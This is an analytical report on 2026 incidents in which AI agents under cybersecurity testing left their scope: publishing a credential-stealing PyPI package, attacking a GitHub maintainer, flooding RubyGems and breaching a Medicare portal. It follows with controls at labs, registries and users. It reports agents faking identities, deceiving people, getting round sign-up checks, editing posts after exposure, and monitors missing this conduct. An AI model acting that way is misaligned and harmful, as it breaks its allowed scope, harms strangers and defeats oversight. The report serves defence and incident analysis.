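The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's reminder was an instruction, while AISI's 16 clarifications were statements of fact. When AISI added an instruction, the attacks stopped in 88% of replays, close to Anthropic's 90%. Mythos 5 may respond better to being told what not to do than to being told who would get hurt. With only 25 replays, though, the true rate of continued attacks could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

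This doesn't explain why Anthropic's notice about the live host worked, since that was also a statement of fact. It may have helped that the notice appeared in the latest output and concerned the connection the model was using, whereas AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still described the model's plan. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that evaluators would often put limits on scope in the prompt, not in such a summary.

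The replays also began at different stages and measured different things. Anthropic inserted its notice before Mythos 5 had committed to the upload, and AISI's replays began when the malicious change was ready to submit. Anthropic's figure of zero covers only uploads by the original route during a short continuation. AISI gave the model up to 50 turns and counted any attack on the maintainer, including attempts and preparations. A model that stops at first has many more chances to resume in 50 turns than in a short continuation. Replaying one run with the same sentence in both positions, for the same number of turns, would help separate these explanations.

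Until someone does that, the cautious approach is for evaluators to state limits as instructions and repeat them often, particularly after the agent summarises its work. Even under the best conditions in either study, about one replay in ten continued.

### Newer models in simulated tests

Weaknesses in the other controls would matter less if later models stayed within their scope. Anthropic tested whether they do, using simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could not be solved within their stated scope. It counted a run as severe if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, the share counted as severe was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

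Anthropic cautions against taking these percentages at face value. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real use combines an impossible task with unclear permission. In every run with a severe action, the model had expressed the correct belief that its surroundings were fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's severe runs, however, the model accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

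The newer models had much lower rates in AISI's 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. AISI's measure is narrower because it excludes, for example, runs in which a model only created a false identity. The newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real.

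A low rate also offers limited protection when a developer runs a test many times. The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is one run in 300. If that rate held on a live network and the runs were independent, the probability of at least one attempt in 1,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/300)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Evaluators run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, according to Anthropic. A better-behaved model attempts fewer harmful actions, but the test environment still has to block the ones it does attempt.

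### Misuse classifiers

The classifiers that testers switch off would have ended the runs behind all three of Anthropic's main incidents. Anthropic applied the classifiers that protect three of its public models to the records of these runs. A single flag is enough to end a session, and all of the classifiers triggered near the start, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run.

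This is good evidence that a member of the public could not easily have used Claude for the same attacks. But a filter that stops a run near its first page of instructions doesn't help an evaluator who wants the run to take place, because it blocks permitted attacks on the simulated company along with attacks on strangers.

Anthropic also tried the classifier from the automatic mode of Claude Code, its programming tool. The classifier decides whether to allow each action before the agent takes it. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic thinks it would have been broadly successful against both. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's. Blocking individual actions suits a cybersecurity test better than banning the whole subject, but this classifier still flags too many actions for Anthropic to use it in such tests.

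### Live monitoring

A live monitor for a cybersecurity test needs a definition of the test's scope so that it can allow attacks on the practice target and stop attacks on anyone else. Anthropic now asks evaluators to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to end any run that goes out of scope.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors in response to those incidents, so it is not yet clear whether they would catch behaviour that their designers did not know about.

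Monitoring after the fact is a weaker substitute for controls on the test environment. Anthropic found that its existing monitor of this kind would probably have missed the PyPI run, and even a perfect monitor would have detected the package only after publication.

A monitor would have had plenty of time to stop the PyPI run before the model published its package. Mythos 5 reached the internet around action 30 and published the package after action 1,395. Anthropic says the runs in its incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If this run's 1,881 actions were spread evenly over that time, the model was online for at least seven hours before it published. An alarm for any unexpected outside connection could have ended the run without anyone having to judge the model's intentions.

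An alert also helps only if a reviewer takes it seriously. In a separate effort to find faulty training tasks, Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A monitor that blocks an action before a person reviews it depends less on the reviewer's judgement, although it will also interrupt some harmless runs.

### Measures at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI

**Anthropic** paused its cybersecurity evaluations in July and has since resumed them, internally and with outside partners. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and uses its own unreleased models to look for ways out of them. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the new requirements that tests be isolated, tasks be solvable, scope be set in writing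 and runs be monitored live. An evaluator that needs internet access must first work out with Anthropic whether the two of them can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

The requirements address the causes of the PyPI incident fairly directly, but a developer still has to trust a partner's set-up, which is where the July failure began. The required check of the connection before every evaluation matters more than the commitment itself.

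**AISI** paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. AISI worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and can now resume most of its evaluations. In a later post, it set the standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Its July set-up would have failed that standard because it depended on the models limiting their own actions and on a stranger's vigilance.

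**OpenAI** paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

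OpenAI has not said whether the agents behind the RubyGems uploads were in training. If they were, removing the live connection from training could prevent a repeat. If they were under evaluation, preventing a repeat depends on whether evaluations are equally isolated.

The three organisations' descriptions of their own controls are weaker evidence than an outsider's attempt to break those controls would be. But the changes address real failures, and none of the three organisations now relies only on the model behaving well.

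### Halting a run and the speed of publication

By the same rough calculation, Mythos 5 averaged between 19 and 65 seconds per action in the PyPI run, so a halt order at OpenAI's speed of 35 seconds would have let through perhaps one or two more actions. AISI needed up to an hour after its alert to end all its runs and isolate the machines.

Publication can be even faster. npm's mirrors once copied each new package within two or three seconds. The malicious litellm versions in March were downloaded about 800 times a minute, or roughly 460 times in 35 seconds and 47,000 times in an hour. The delay matters much less for a new package that few people want. At the average rate for mlflow-ui before its quarantine, fewer than one new host would have installed it in 35 seconds.

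Halting an agent limits what it does next but doesn't prevent others from installing what it has already published. About 60 actions after it started publishing in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 began collecting credentials from machines that had installed its package. By the same estimate, this was at least 19 minutes after publishing started. Even a fairly slow halt after the first upload would therefore probably have kept the model out of the security vendor's database, though the package would still have run on the scanners.

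The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order to halt. In AISI's test, up to three days passed between the first out-of-scope action and the alert, so cutting the halt time from an hour to 35 seconds would have shortened that incident by less than 2%. A monitor that blocked the pull request would have left nothing on GitHub for the student to find.

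## Controls at registries and among users

Registries and users can also limit the harm from a test agent. A registry can refuse an account or an upload, check a package before publishing it, or block it afterwards. Users can wait before installing a new version, or install it where it can do little damage.

### Limits on accounts and uploads

In April 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents flooded the registry, RubyGems (2026) described two new defences. It had rewritten its check of each package's metadata so that attackers could no longer use a malformed file against the server. It had also started comparing users' passwords with a public list of leaked ones, and found 1,166 accounts at risk. Neither measure prevents a stranger from opening new accounts and uploading well-formed junk. Kitts and colleagues report that the agents did this on a large scale after getting around the registry's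 email confirmation.

RubyGems responded by limiting sign-ups, a control that takes effect before anything is published. According to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026), the registry worked with the infrastructure company Fastly on stricter limits on account creation and a firewall to filter suspicious requests. The agents' later batches were much smaller. The limits may have helped, or the agents may have had fewer tasks that led them to RubyGems.

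A cap on uploads per account would probably do less. In an earlier spam campaign, PyPI found that over 250 new accounts had published more than 1,500 projects, or about six each, which would not be unusual for an honest programmer. PyPI responded by barring the email domain inbox.ru, but such bans also shut out legitimate users. PyPI had also stopped accepting Outlook and Hotmail addresses, and readmitted them only when it had a better way to check an address's reputation.

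Sign-up checks also slowed Mythos 5, which spent most of its run trying to get a PyPI account. But these checks only delay a persistent agent that needs one account for one package.

### Proof of who is publishing

Stronger authentication makes it harder to publish under someone else's name. PyPI has required two-factor authentication since the beginning of 2024, so publishers need a password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. Automated build systems can't easily provide the second proof each time, so many use a long-lived token instead, and anyone who steals the token can publish.

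Trusted publishing removes the need for that token. A maintainer first tells the registry which repository and workflow (an automated release script) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived, signed statement that identifies the workflow, and the registry checks this against the maintainer's settings. In 2025 PyPI reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing and that it accounted for over 20% of uploads.

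These controls act before publication and mainly protect existing packages. Among the agent incidents, they matter most for the attempt to steal RubyGems users' keys, because a stolen key is less useful if the registry also requires a second proof of identity. They would not have stopped mlflow-ui, which Mythos 5 published from its own account.

They also would not have helped if the maintainer of myNetwork had accepted the agent's pull request, because the malware would then have been part of the genuine project. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes a worm that published through projects' real release workflows, so the proof of origin on each bad version was genuine. Filling in a stricter setting, which many maintainers leave blank, would have stopped part of that attack.

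The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* recommends that small, security-critical projects consider publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor authentication. This approach involves fewer hidden steps than an automated workflow, but it can slow larger teams down.

### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), an article contributed to the technology site The Next Web in October 2026, covers research by the vendor Bloom Security. It reports that npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, which together had over 10 million downloads. GitHub fixed the flaw on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

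GitHub does not appear to have published its own account of the flaw, so these figures and dates come from a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Other GitHub material makes the basic claim plausible. According to npm's official documentation, *Trusted publishers*, maintainers enter the names of the repository, its owner and the workflow. In April, GitHub (2026) described a similar weakness in how workflows sign in to cloud services. If a repository's name passed to a new owner, that owner could obtain tokens that matched the previous owner's. To address this, GitHub added permanent ID numbers, automatically for repositories created after June 18.

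The average vulnerable package had about 6,700 downloads in total, while axios has at least 100 million a week, so most of the vulnerable packages were probably little used. Bloom's figures show how many packages an attacker could have targeted, not how many were attacked.

### Scanning before installation

In July 2026 npm announced that it would scan each new package after upload but before anyone can install it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives a typical delay of five minutes, or 15 minutes or more at busy times. After the scan, npm releases the package, blocks it or holds it for manual review. A publisher may be able to appeal a block.

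Scanning packages before publication is a considerable improvement on removing malware after people have installed it. But OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* points out that GitHub was already scanning every npm package in April and the outbreaks happened anyway. GitHub has not published what share of malware the scanner catches. OpenSourceMalware expects it to catch crude and familiar attacks but miss code that waits before acting, or malware that arrives in a later update.

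The same critic says a five-minute delay contradicts GitHub's April statement that a human reviews every detection. The announcement mostly resolves this, because five minutes is the typical wait across all packages. Most packages are harmless, so npm can release them quickly and still hold suspicious ones for a person to review. It is unclear how often npm blocks a package without human review.

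False alarms are a serious problem because malware is rare. If p is the share of packages that are malicious, s the share of malware that a scanner catches, and f the share of harmless packages that it flags by mistake, then the share of its alerts that are correct is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

One scan found that roughly one package in 1,000 on PyPI was malicious. At that rate, if a scanner caught all malware and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless packages, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless packages.

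*A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) found that some of PyPI's own malware checks raised alerts more often for harmless packages than for malicious ones. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* explains that a 5% false-alarm rate would leave administrators with thousands of packages to inspect each week. It also reports that PyPI no longer uses those checks. The registry relies on outside researchers to scan new packages and report malware.

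A scan like npm's might have kept mlflow-ui from reaching any of the 15 hosts, including the scanner that leaked credentials, but only if it had quickly recognised an unfamiliar package as malware. The public malware entry for mlflow-ui is dated 16 minutes after the project was created, about as long as npm's slower scans take.

The RubyGems packages were more conspicuous, so a scanner would probably have stopped many of them from reaching users. But if the registry had held all 2,000 for manual review, its staff would have needed about 33 hours at one minute per package.

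### Quarantine at PyPI

PyPI's quarantine acts after publication and prevents further installs. Administrators began using it in August 2024, and PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how it works:

1. Someone reports a project as malware. Any logged-in user can do this with a button on the project's page, which PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced. Selected security researchers can also send reports directly from their own software.
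2. An administrator puts the project in quarantine. Since then, PyPI has added an automatic system that does this when the reports carry enough weight.
3. PyPI hides the project from the index that installers read, so ordinary install commands fail. The owner can't change the project, but the owner, researchers and administrators can still see its status.
4. An administrator reviews the project and either restores or deletes it. After a deletion, PyPI often bars anyone from reusing the name.

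Before quarantine existed, an administrator's main option was deletion, which is very hard to reverse. Quarantine is easy to undo, so an administrator can act on a credible report at night, from a phone, and investigate later.

By the end of December 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects. They restored one, whose owner had obfuscated its code in violation of PyPI's rules and then corrected the violation. They deleted the rest. This error rate is very low, but administrators had chosen every case themselves, so it does not show how often the automatic system is wrong.

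When PyPI planned its automatic quarantine, it considered requiring two reports from selected researchers, or one from a researcher and one from an ordinary user. Requiring two reports prevents one person from taking a legitimate project offline, but the registry has to wait for the second report. Automation saves administrators time, but its speed still depends on how quickly people send reports. PyPI credits trusted reporters with triggering the automatic quarantine in the telnyx attack in March 2026, which came an hour and 57 minutes after the first report. In the litellm attack, quarantine came 72 minutes after the first report.

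Quarantining mlflow-ui within 18 minutes probably prevented installs by real developers, but it came too late for the 15 hosts. Quarantine works best for new packages. In the 2024 design it covered a whole project, so quarantining a hijacked package would have blocked the good versions along with the bad one.

### npm's changes and staged release

npm introduced several more controls after the outbreaks of 2025. GitHub presented most of them in July 2026 as ways to interrupt different steps of an attack, since no single measure stops them all.

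| Date | Change at npm | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Optional cooldown in the installer | Before installation |
| May 2026 | Optional staged publishing | After upload, before release |
| June 2026 | Important accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | Before publication |
| July 2026 | Installation scripts off by default | During installation |
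| July 2026 | Scanning of new packages announced | After upload, before release |
| October 2026 | Fix to trusted publishing, according to Bloom | Before publication |
| About January 2027 | One class of tokens can no longer publish directly | Before publication |

Staged publishing separates uploading a package from releasing it. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a build system uploads the finished package to a queue, and a maintainer must approve it with a second proof of identity before anyone can install it. A stolen token that only allows staging cannot release a package. In September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can approve a package only after npm finishes scanning it. GitHub recommends allowing automated workflows to stage packages but not to publish them directly.

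This rule might have interrupted the Shai-Hulud worm, which depended on stolen tokens. At RubyGems, a similar rule would have made stolen keys much less useful to OpenAI's agents. It would do little to stop an agent from publishing a new package from its own account, because the agent would be the maintainer and may be able to approve its own upload.

### How long a cooldown has to be

A cooldown makes a user's installer ignore any version that has not been public for a set time, so the user chooses an older version or waits. In November 2025 William Woodruff, a co-author of the proposal to limit deletions on PyPI, checked cooldowns against ten past supply-chain attacks. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, reports that eight of the ten gave attackers a window of less than a week. A seven-day cooldown would have blocked most of them.

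Ten attacks is a small sample, and if they were randomly selected, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Woodruff himself accepted that cooldowns "won't stop all attackers", in a passage Willison quotes in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. The blogger insanitybit (2025) was more sceptical in *On dependency cooldowns*, conceding only that cooldowns are easy.

Even a short wait looks useful in Santos-Grueiro's slightly larger sample of 12 attacks. A one-day cooldown would have blocked at least 36 of the 41 malicious releases (88%), and a three-day cooldown would have blocked all 40 whose removal time is known. But two of Woodruff's ten attacks lasted a week or more, so the result depends on which attacks a researcher includes.

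Both samples include only attacks that somebody noticed, and Santos-Grueiro's covers only hijacked packages. New malicious packages can go undiscovered for months, and a seven-day cooldown does not stop anyone from installing them after the first week, though it would have been enough for mlflow-ui.

### Which tools have cooldowns

Support for cooldowns spread quickly after September 2025. Nesbitt has kept a list, and Robert checked the npm registry for the release dates of several npm and pnpm versions.

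| Tool | Used for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | Since September 2025; 24 hours by default since April 2026 |
| Yarn and Bun | JavaScript | Since September and October 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | Since February 2026 |
| uv, pip and Poetry | Python | All three support it; uv has accepted waits such as "one week" since December 2025 |
| Bundler | Ruby | Since June 2026 |
| Hex | Elixir | Since version 2.5 |
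| Cargo | Rust | Experimental since August 2026 |
| Dependabot | Automatic updates | Three days by default since July 2026 |
| Renovate | Automatic updates | Three days for npm packages in its recommended settings |
| Snyk | Automatic updates | Fixed at 21 days |

Cooldowns were still under discussion for Go, Composer (for PHP) and Dart, and Nesbitt found no such discussion for the Java tools Maven and Gradle. A cooldown was added to Bundler three weeks after the RubyGems flood. RubyGems now explains in its guide how to set one, using seven days as an example, and is testing the same option for packages that people install without Bundler.

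AI coding agents make these settings more important. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. A cooldown in npm's settings applies to any command that runs npm on that machine with those settings, no matter who suggested it, and PyPI recommends setting cooldowns for a whole machine for this reason. ActiveState's *Beyond dependency cooldowns* argues that the cooldown does not bind an agent that suggests an install command, which seems overstated. But an agent can avoid the wait if it uses a different installer, an old version of npm or another machine, so a company has to check all of these.

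### Whether someone else has to install first

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns depend on harm to other people. Those who install new releases without waiting become unpaid testers, and everyone else benefits when they get hacked and raise the alarm. Paterson's argument implies that if everyone waited, nobody would notice the malware until the wait ended.

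Whether this is right depends on how people discover malware. Suppose that users would normally install a bad version r times an hour, that a share u of these installs now wait, and that the registry acts only after k victims. The others install the package r × (1 − u) times an hour, so it takes k / (r × (1 − u)) hours to reach k victims. The total number of victims is

r × (1 − u) × k / (r × (1 − u)) = k

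The number of people hurt does not depend on the share who wait, so cooldowns change only who gets hurt. If detection takes longer than the cooldown, people who waited get hurt too.

Now suppose that scanners find the malware and the registry removes it after T hours, however many users install it. The number of victims is

r × (1 − u) × T

which falls as more people wait. For example, take a package with 1,000 installs an hour and a registry that removes malware after 500 victims. Without cooldowns, removal takes half an hour. If 90% of installs wait, it takes five hours, with the same 500 victims. If scanners instead lead to removal after half an hour in both cases, cooldowns reduce the number of victims from 500 to 50.

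The usual reply to Paterson is that the second case is closer to reality, because security firms examine new packages without waiting for victims. There is good evidence that they do. Heffner's *Patch fast let it bake* reports that Socket flagged the malicious axios release about six minutes after publication. Scanners were apparently also the first to install mlflow-ui.

However, scanners aren't always the first to catch a malicious release. PyPI attributes the reports it received about litellm in March to concerned users, though some of them may have worked for security firms. At the average download rate during the attack, the malicious versions had about 62,000 downloads before the first report.

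A malicious release can also stay available after it is detected. The axios release stayed up for about three hours, roughly 97% of that time after Socket had flagged it. During that period, anyone without a cooldown or Socket's product could still install it.

Scanners can also miss code that runs only under certain conditions, and as cooldowns spread, attackers have more reason to delay their malware. ActiveState quotes a warning from the security company Datadog that patient attackers may delay their code until the cooldown ends. ActiveState has an interest in this warning because it sells an alternative to public registries, but the warning is reasonable. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* still recommends waiting at least a day, which would have stopped the axios attack from spreading.

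A cooldown on installing new packages also can't protect a security firm whose job is to examine them before everyone else, such as the one whose scanner leaked credentials to Mythos 5. Because somebody still has to install first, a cooldown can only move the risk from unprepared users to firms that should be prepared.

### Delays for everyone

Some critics would prefer the registry to impose the delay, so that users don't have to protect themselves by leaving the risk to others. Paterson favours an upload queue. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes phased rollouts, in which a new version becomes available to some users before others. The axios attack coincided with the start of the working day in Melbourne. A phased rollout could spread the risk of installing a new version first more evenly across time zones.

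Operating system distributors already use delays. Nesbitt explains that new software for Debian, a version of Linux, first enters an "unstable" edition and normally moves to the testing edition after two to ten days. On a smaller scale, gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, offers a feed with a 48-hour delay.

A queue at the registry is fairer than cooldowns, provided that scanners can examine packages while they are in the queue. It would have kept OpenAI's junk packages away from ordinary users and given RubyGems time to delete them. But every honest publisher would also have to wait, and the registry would have to run the queue. Cooldowns are available now and require little work from the registry's staff.

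### Security fixes that have to wait

A cooldown can also delay a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate skip the cooldown for security updates by default. Hex lifts it when the version a project currently uses has a published security warning. Users of pip, uv and Bundler can override the cooldown for an urgent update.

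These exceptions only work if someone has identified the update as a security fix. If a maintainer repairs a flaw without announcing it, the cooldown delays the fix like any other update. Anyone who uses pip's cooldown without a vulnerability scanner may also not know that they need to override it.

How long to wait therefore depends on the project. Waiting three days instead of one would have blocked up to five more of Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases, but delayed unannounced fixes by two more days. This is probably a good trade for most projects. A 21-day wait is harder to justify on the same data, although it could help against malware that takes longer to discover.

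### Fixed versions, install scripts and isolation

**Fixed versions** protect projects from releases they did not choose. The form of lock file that PyPI recommends records each package's version and a checksum for each file, so the installer rejects a file that someone has changed. A list of version numbers alone doesn't detect such changes. If an agent had used a stolen RubyGems key to publish a bad update, projects with lock files would have kept the old version until someone updated the lock file. A lock file doesn't protect the first install of a new package, and if a project updates during an attack, the file can record the bad version.

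**Blocking install scripts** stops a package from running those scripts during installation. npm v12 does this by default, and also blocks an automatic build step that some packages use without declaring a script, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). pnpm switched off install scripts in January 2025, 18 months before npm, according to Robert. Python users can get much of the same protection by accepting only ready-built wheels. If mlflow-ui's harmful code ran only during a build, this could have stopped it from running on a machine that downloaded the package without using it. But scanners often run a package's code on purpose, so they need a different protection.

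**Isolation** limits what the code can reach after installation. It protected Demir and GitHub, but not the security vendor whose scanner held working credentials. An isolated machine should also have no more network access than the job needs. Isolation takes more work than a cooldown, but it still helps when everyone has missed the malware.

### Who pays

GitHub pays for npm's scanner, but publishers suffer when it blocks a legitimate release. npm also asks the makers of legitimate security tools that resemble malware to declare the resemblance permanently and explain it in a separate file. OpenSourceMalware complains that only honest publishers will comply. Staged publishing adds a few minutes of work to each release for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

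PyPI's quarantine depends on one full-time safety employee, a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, pays for the employee. PyPI reported that the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, funded its second external security audit. Security firms do much of the scanning at their own expense and recover the cost from customers.

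Alpha-Omega sponsors a search at RubyGems for flaws in the most important packages, and Anthropic provides access to its models for the work, according to Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Ruby's defenses with AI*. The article dates from April 2026, before any of the documented incidents, so Anthropic's contribution is not compensation for one. The contribution is meant for finding bugs in existing packages, not for handling a flood of new ones.

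According to ReversingLabs, foundations and companies behind several registries have warned that their funding is near breaking point. A test agent that publishes by mistake gives them more work and no extra income.

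## Discovery, notification and repair

After a registry deletes a harmful package, most of the remaining repair, such as replacing leaked keys, is up to the people it affected, and they can't start until they know they were affected. In several of the 2026 incidents, the owners of a system learned that an agent had been inside it only when the agent's developer told them, days or months later.

A stolen key stays usable for the sum of three waits:

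time usable = (theft to discovery) + (discovery to notice) + (notice to replacement)

The developer has most control over discovery and notification, because it holds the agent's logs. The total time for discovery, notification and repair also matters when an agent has found a security flaw in someone else's system, because other attackers can find and use the flaw until the owner hears about it.

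A key stolen by a test agent is in one respect less urgent to deal with than one stolen by a criminal, because the agent stops using it when the run ends. The attacker behind October's malicious litellm release, by contrast, was testing stolen credentials within hours. But a copy of the agent's stolen key may remain where a stranger can find it. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 sent the security vendor's credentials to a collection point it had set up. Anthropic does not appear to have said what happened to the copies there.

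### From action to disclosure

All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Agent's actions | Discovery by the organisation responsible | Private notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January, exact date unknown | August, exact date unknown | By September 9, exact date unknown | September 9 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and research model | The earliest in April, other dates unknown | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
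| Anthropic, PyPI | July 18 | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| AISI, GitHub | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | By August 4, exact date unknown | August 4 |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May 5 to June 18, mostly May 11 and 12 | Unknown | None known before September 11 | September 11, by outside researchers and the press |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 |

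AISI discovered its incident while the agents were still running. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs by searching old records, and both began looking after Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents in its systems. Hugging Face disclosed that intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

### Anthropic's two searches

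Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by July 24 it had identified three incidents. On July 27, it sent notices to Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30.

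The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 16,000 for an even chance of finding one of the six, so searching with software was the only practical option.

The first search also missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. They included the January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Gathering records for an outside reviewer therefore exposed the incident before METR had published anything about it.

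Anthropic reported in September that it had then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. Finding all four known incidents is statistically compatible with a search that catches only about 40% of such cases, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Transcripts can also mislead a model that reviews them. For example, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors accepted Mythos 5's reasoning in the PyPI run that the environment was simulated. The first scan avoided this problem because whether a network address is public doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

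The three days between finding the incidents and sending the notices included a weekend. The security vendor received its notice nine days after the upload. That is quick compared with the other cases, but many times longer than a criminal would need.

### AISI's work with GitHub

AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, three days after the activity began, but material its agents had left was still on GitHub. Before going public, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done, and GitHub confirmed that some of this activity broke its terms of service. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove the material and notify the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

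Working through the platform makes sense because GitHub can remove an account and may be able to reach users whose contact details an evaluator doesn't have. It also helps inform people who would otherwise never learn that they had been arguing with an AI agent.

AISI has also looked for earlier cases. By August it had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews. It doesn't appear to have published its findings.

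Lowenstein Sandler notes that the agent edited its earlier public posts after Demir exposed it, so the project's page was no longer a reliable record of what the agent had written. The firm recommends keeping logs that an agent can't alter. AISI's record of the agent's reasoning was also incomplete, because the model's provider had supplied only summaries.

### Four months at RubyGems

RubyGems noticed the flood of packages immediately, but nobody told it whose agents were responsible until outside researchers named OpenAI on September 11, 123 days after the main uploads began on May 11. There was also evidence inside the company. Kitts and colleagues date the first message that agents posted on one of OpenAI's own package servers to May 12.

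RubyGems could delete the junk packages without knowing who was responsible for them. However, the server flaw that the agents had tried to exploit was not fixed until July 9, and a warning in May could have brought the fix forward by about eight weeks. A warning then would also have made it easier to establish whether the agents had stolen any keys, because RubyGems keeps its access logs for a limited time and the relevant entries were more likely to still exist.

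It is unknown when OpenAI realised that its agents had done this. Willison thinks the company either still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face incident, or knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. He considers both bad. Anthropic overlooked an incident in a much smaller set of records, which makes the first possibility more plausible. But OpenAI had found the Medicare breach in its retrospective review by mid-August, and the RubyGems packages, hundreds of them with "oai" in their names, were public the whole time.

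### The Medicare portal

In June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The incident did not involve a software registry, but the delays are unusually easy to follow because Australia's parliament has since published the correspondence.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company wrote to Services Australia about the breach on September 10, 83 days after it happened and about 29 days after documenting it.

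OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems, and Services Australia first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay, although OpenAI could have expected that reporting a breach of a government system would take more than an email to a general inbox.

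Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

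A short private notice can go out on the day of discovery, with the analysis to follow, because an owner can fix a vulnerability or change a password without knowing why the agent acted. There is a good case for checking the analysis before sharing it, since hasty accounts contain mistakes. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw some of its July claims about what its models believed.

OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. Services Australia could still confirm the vulnerability in September, so the portal had apparently been open for nearly three months to anyone else who found it.

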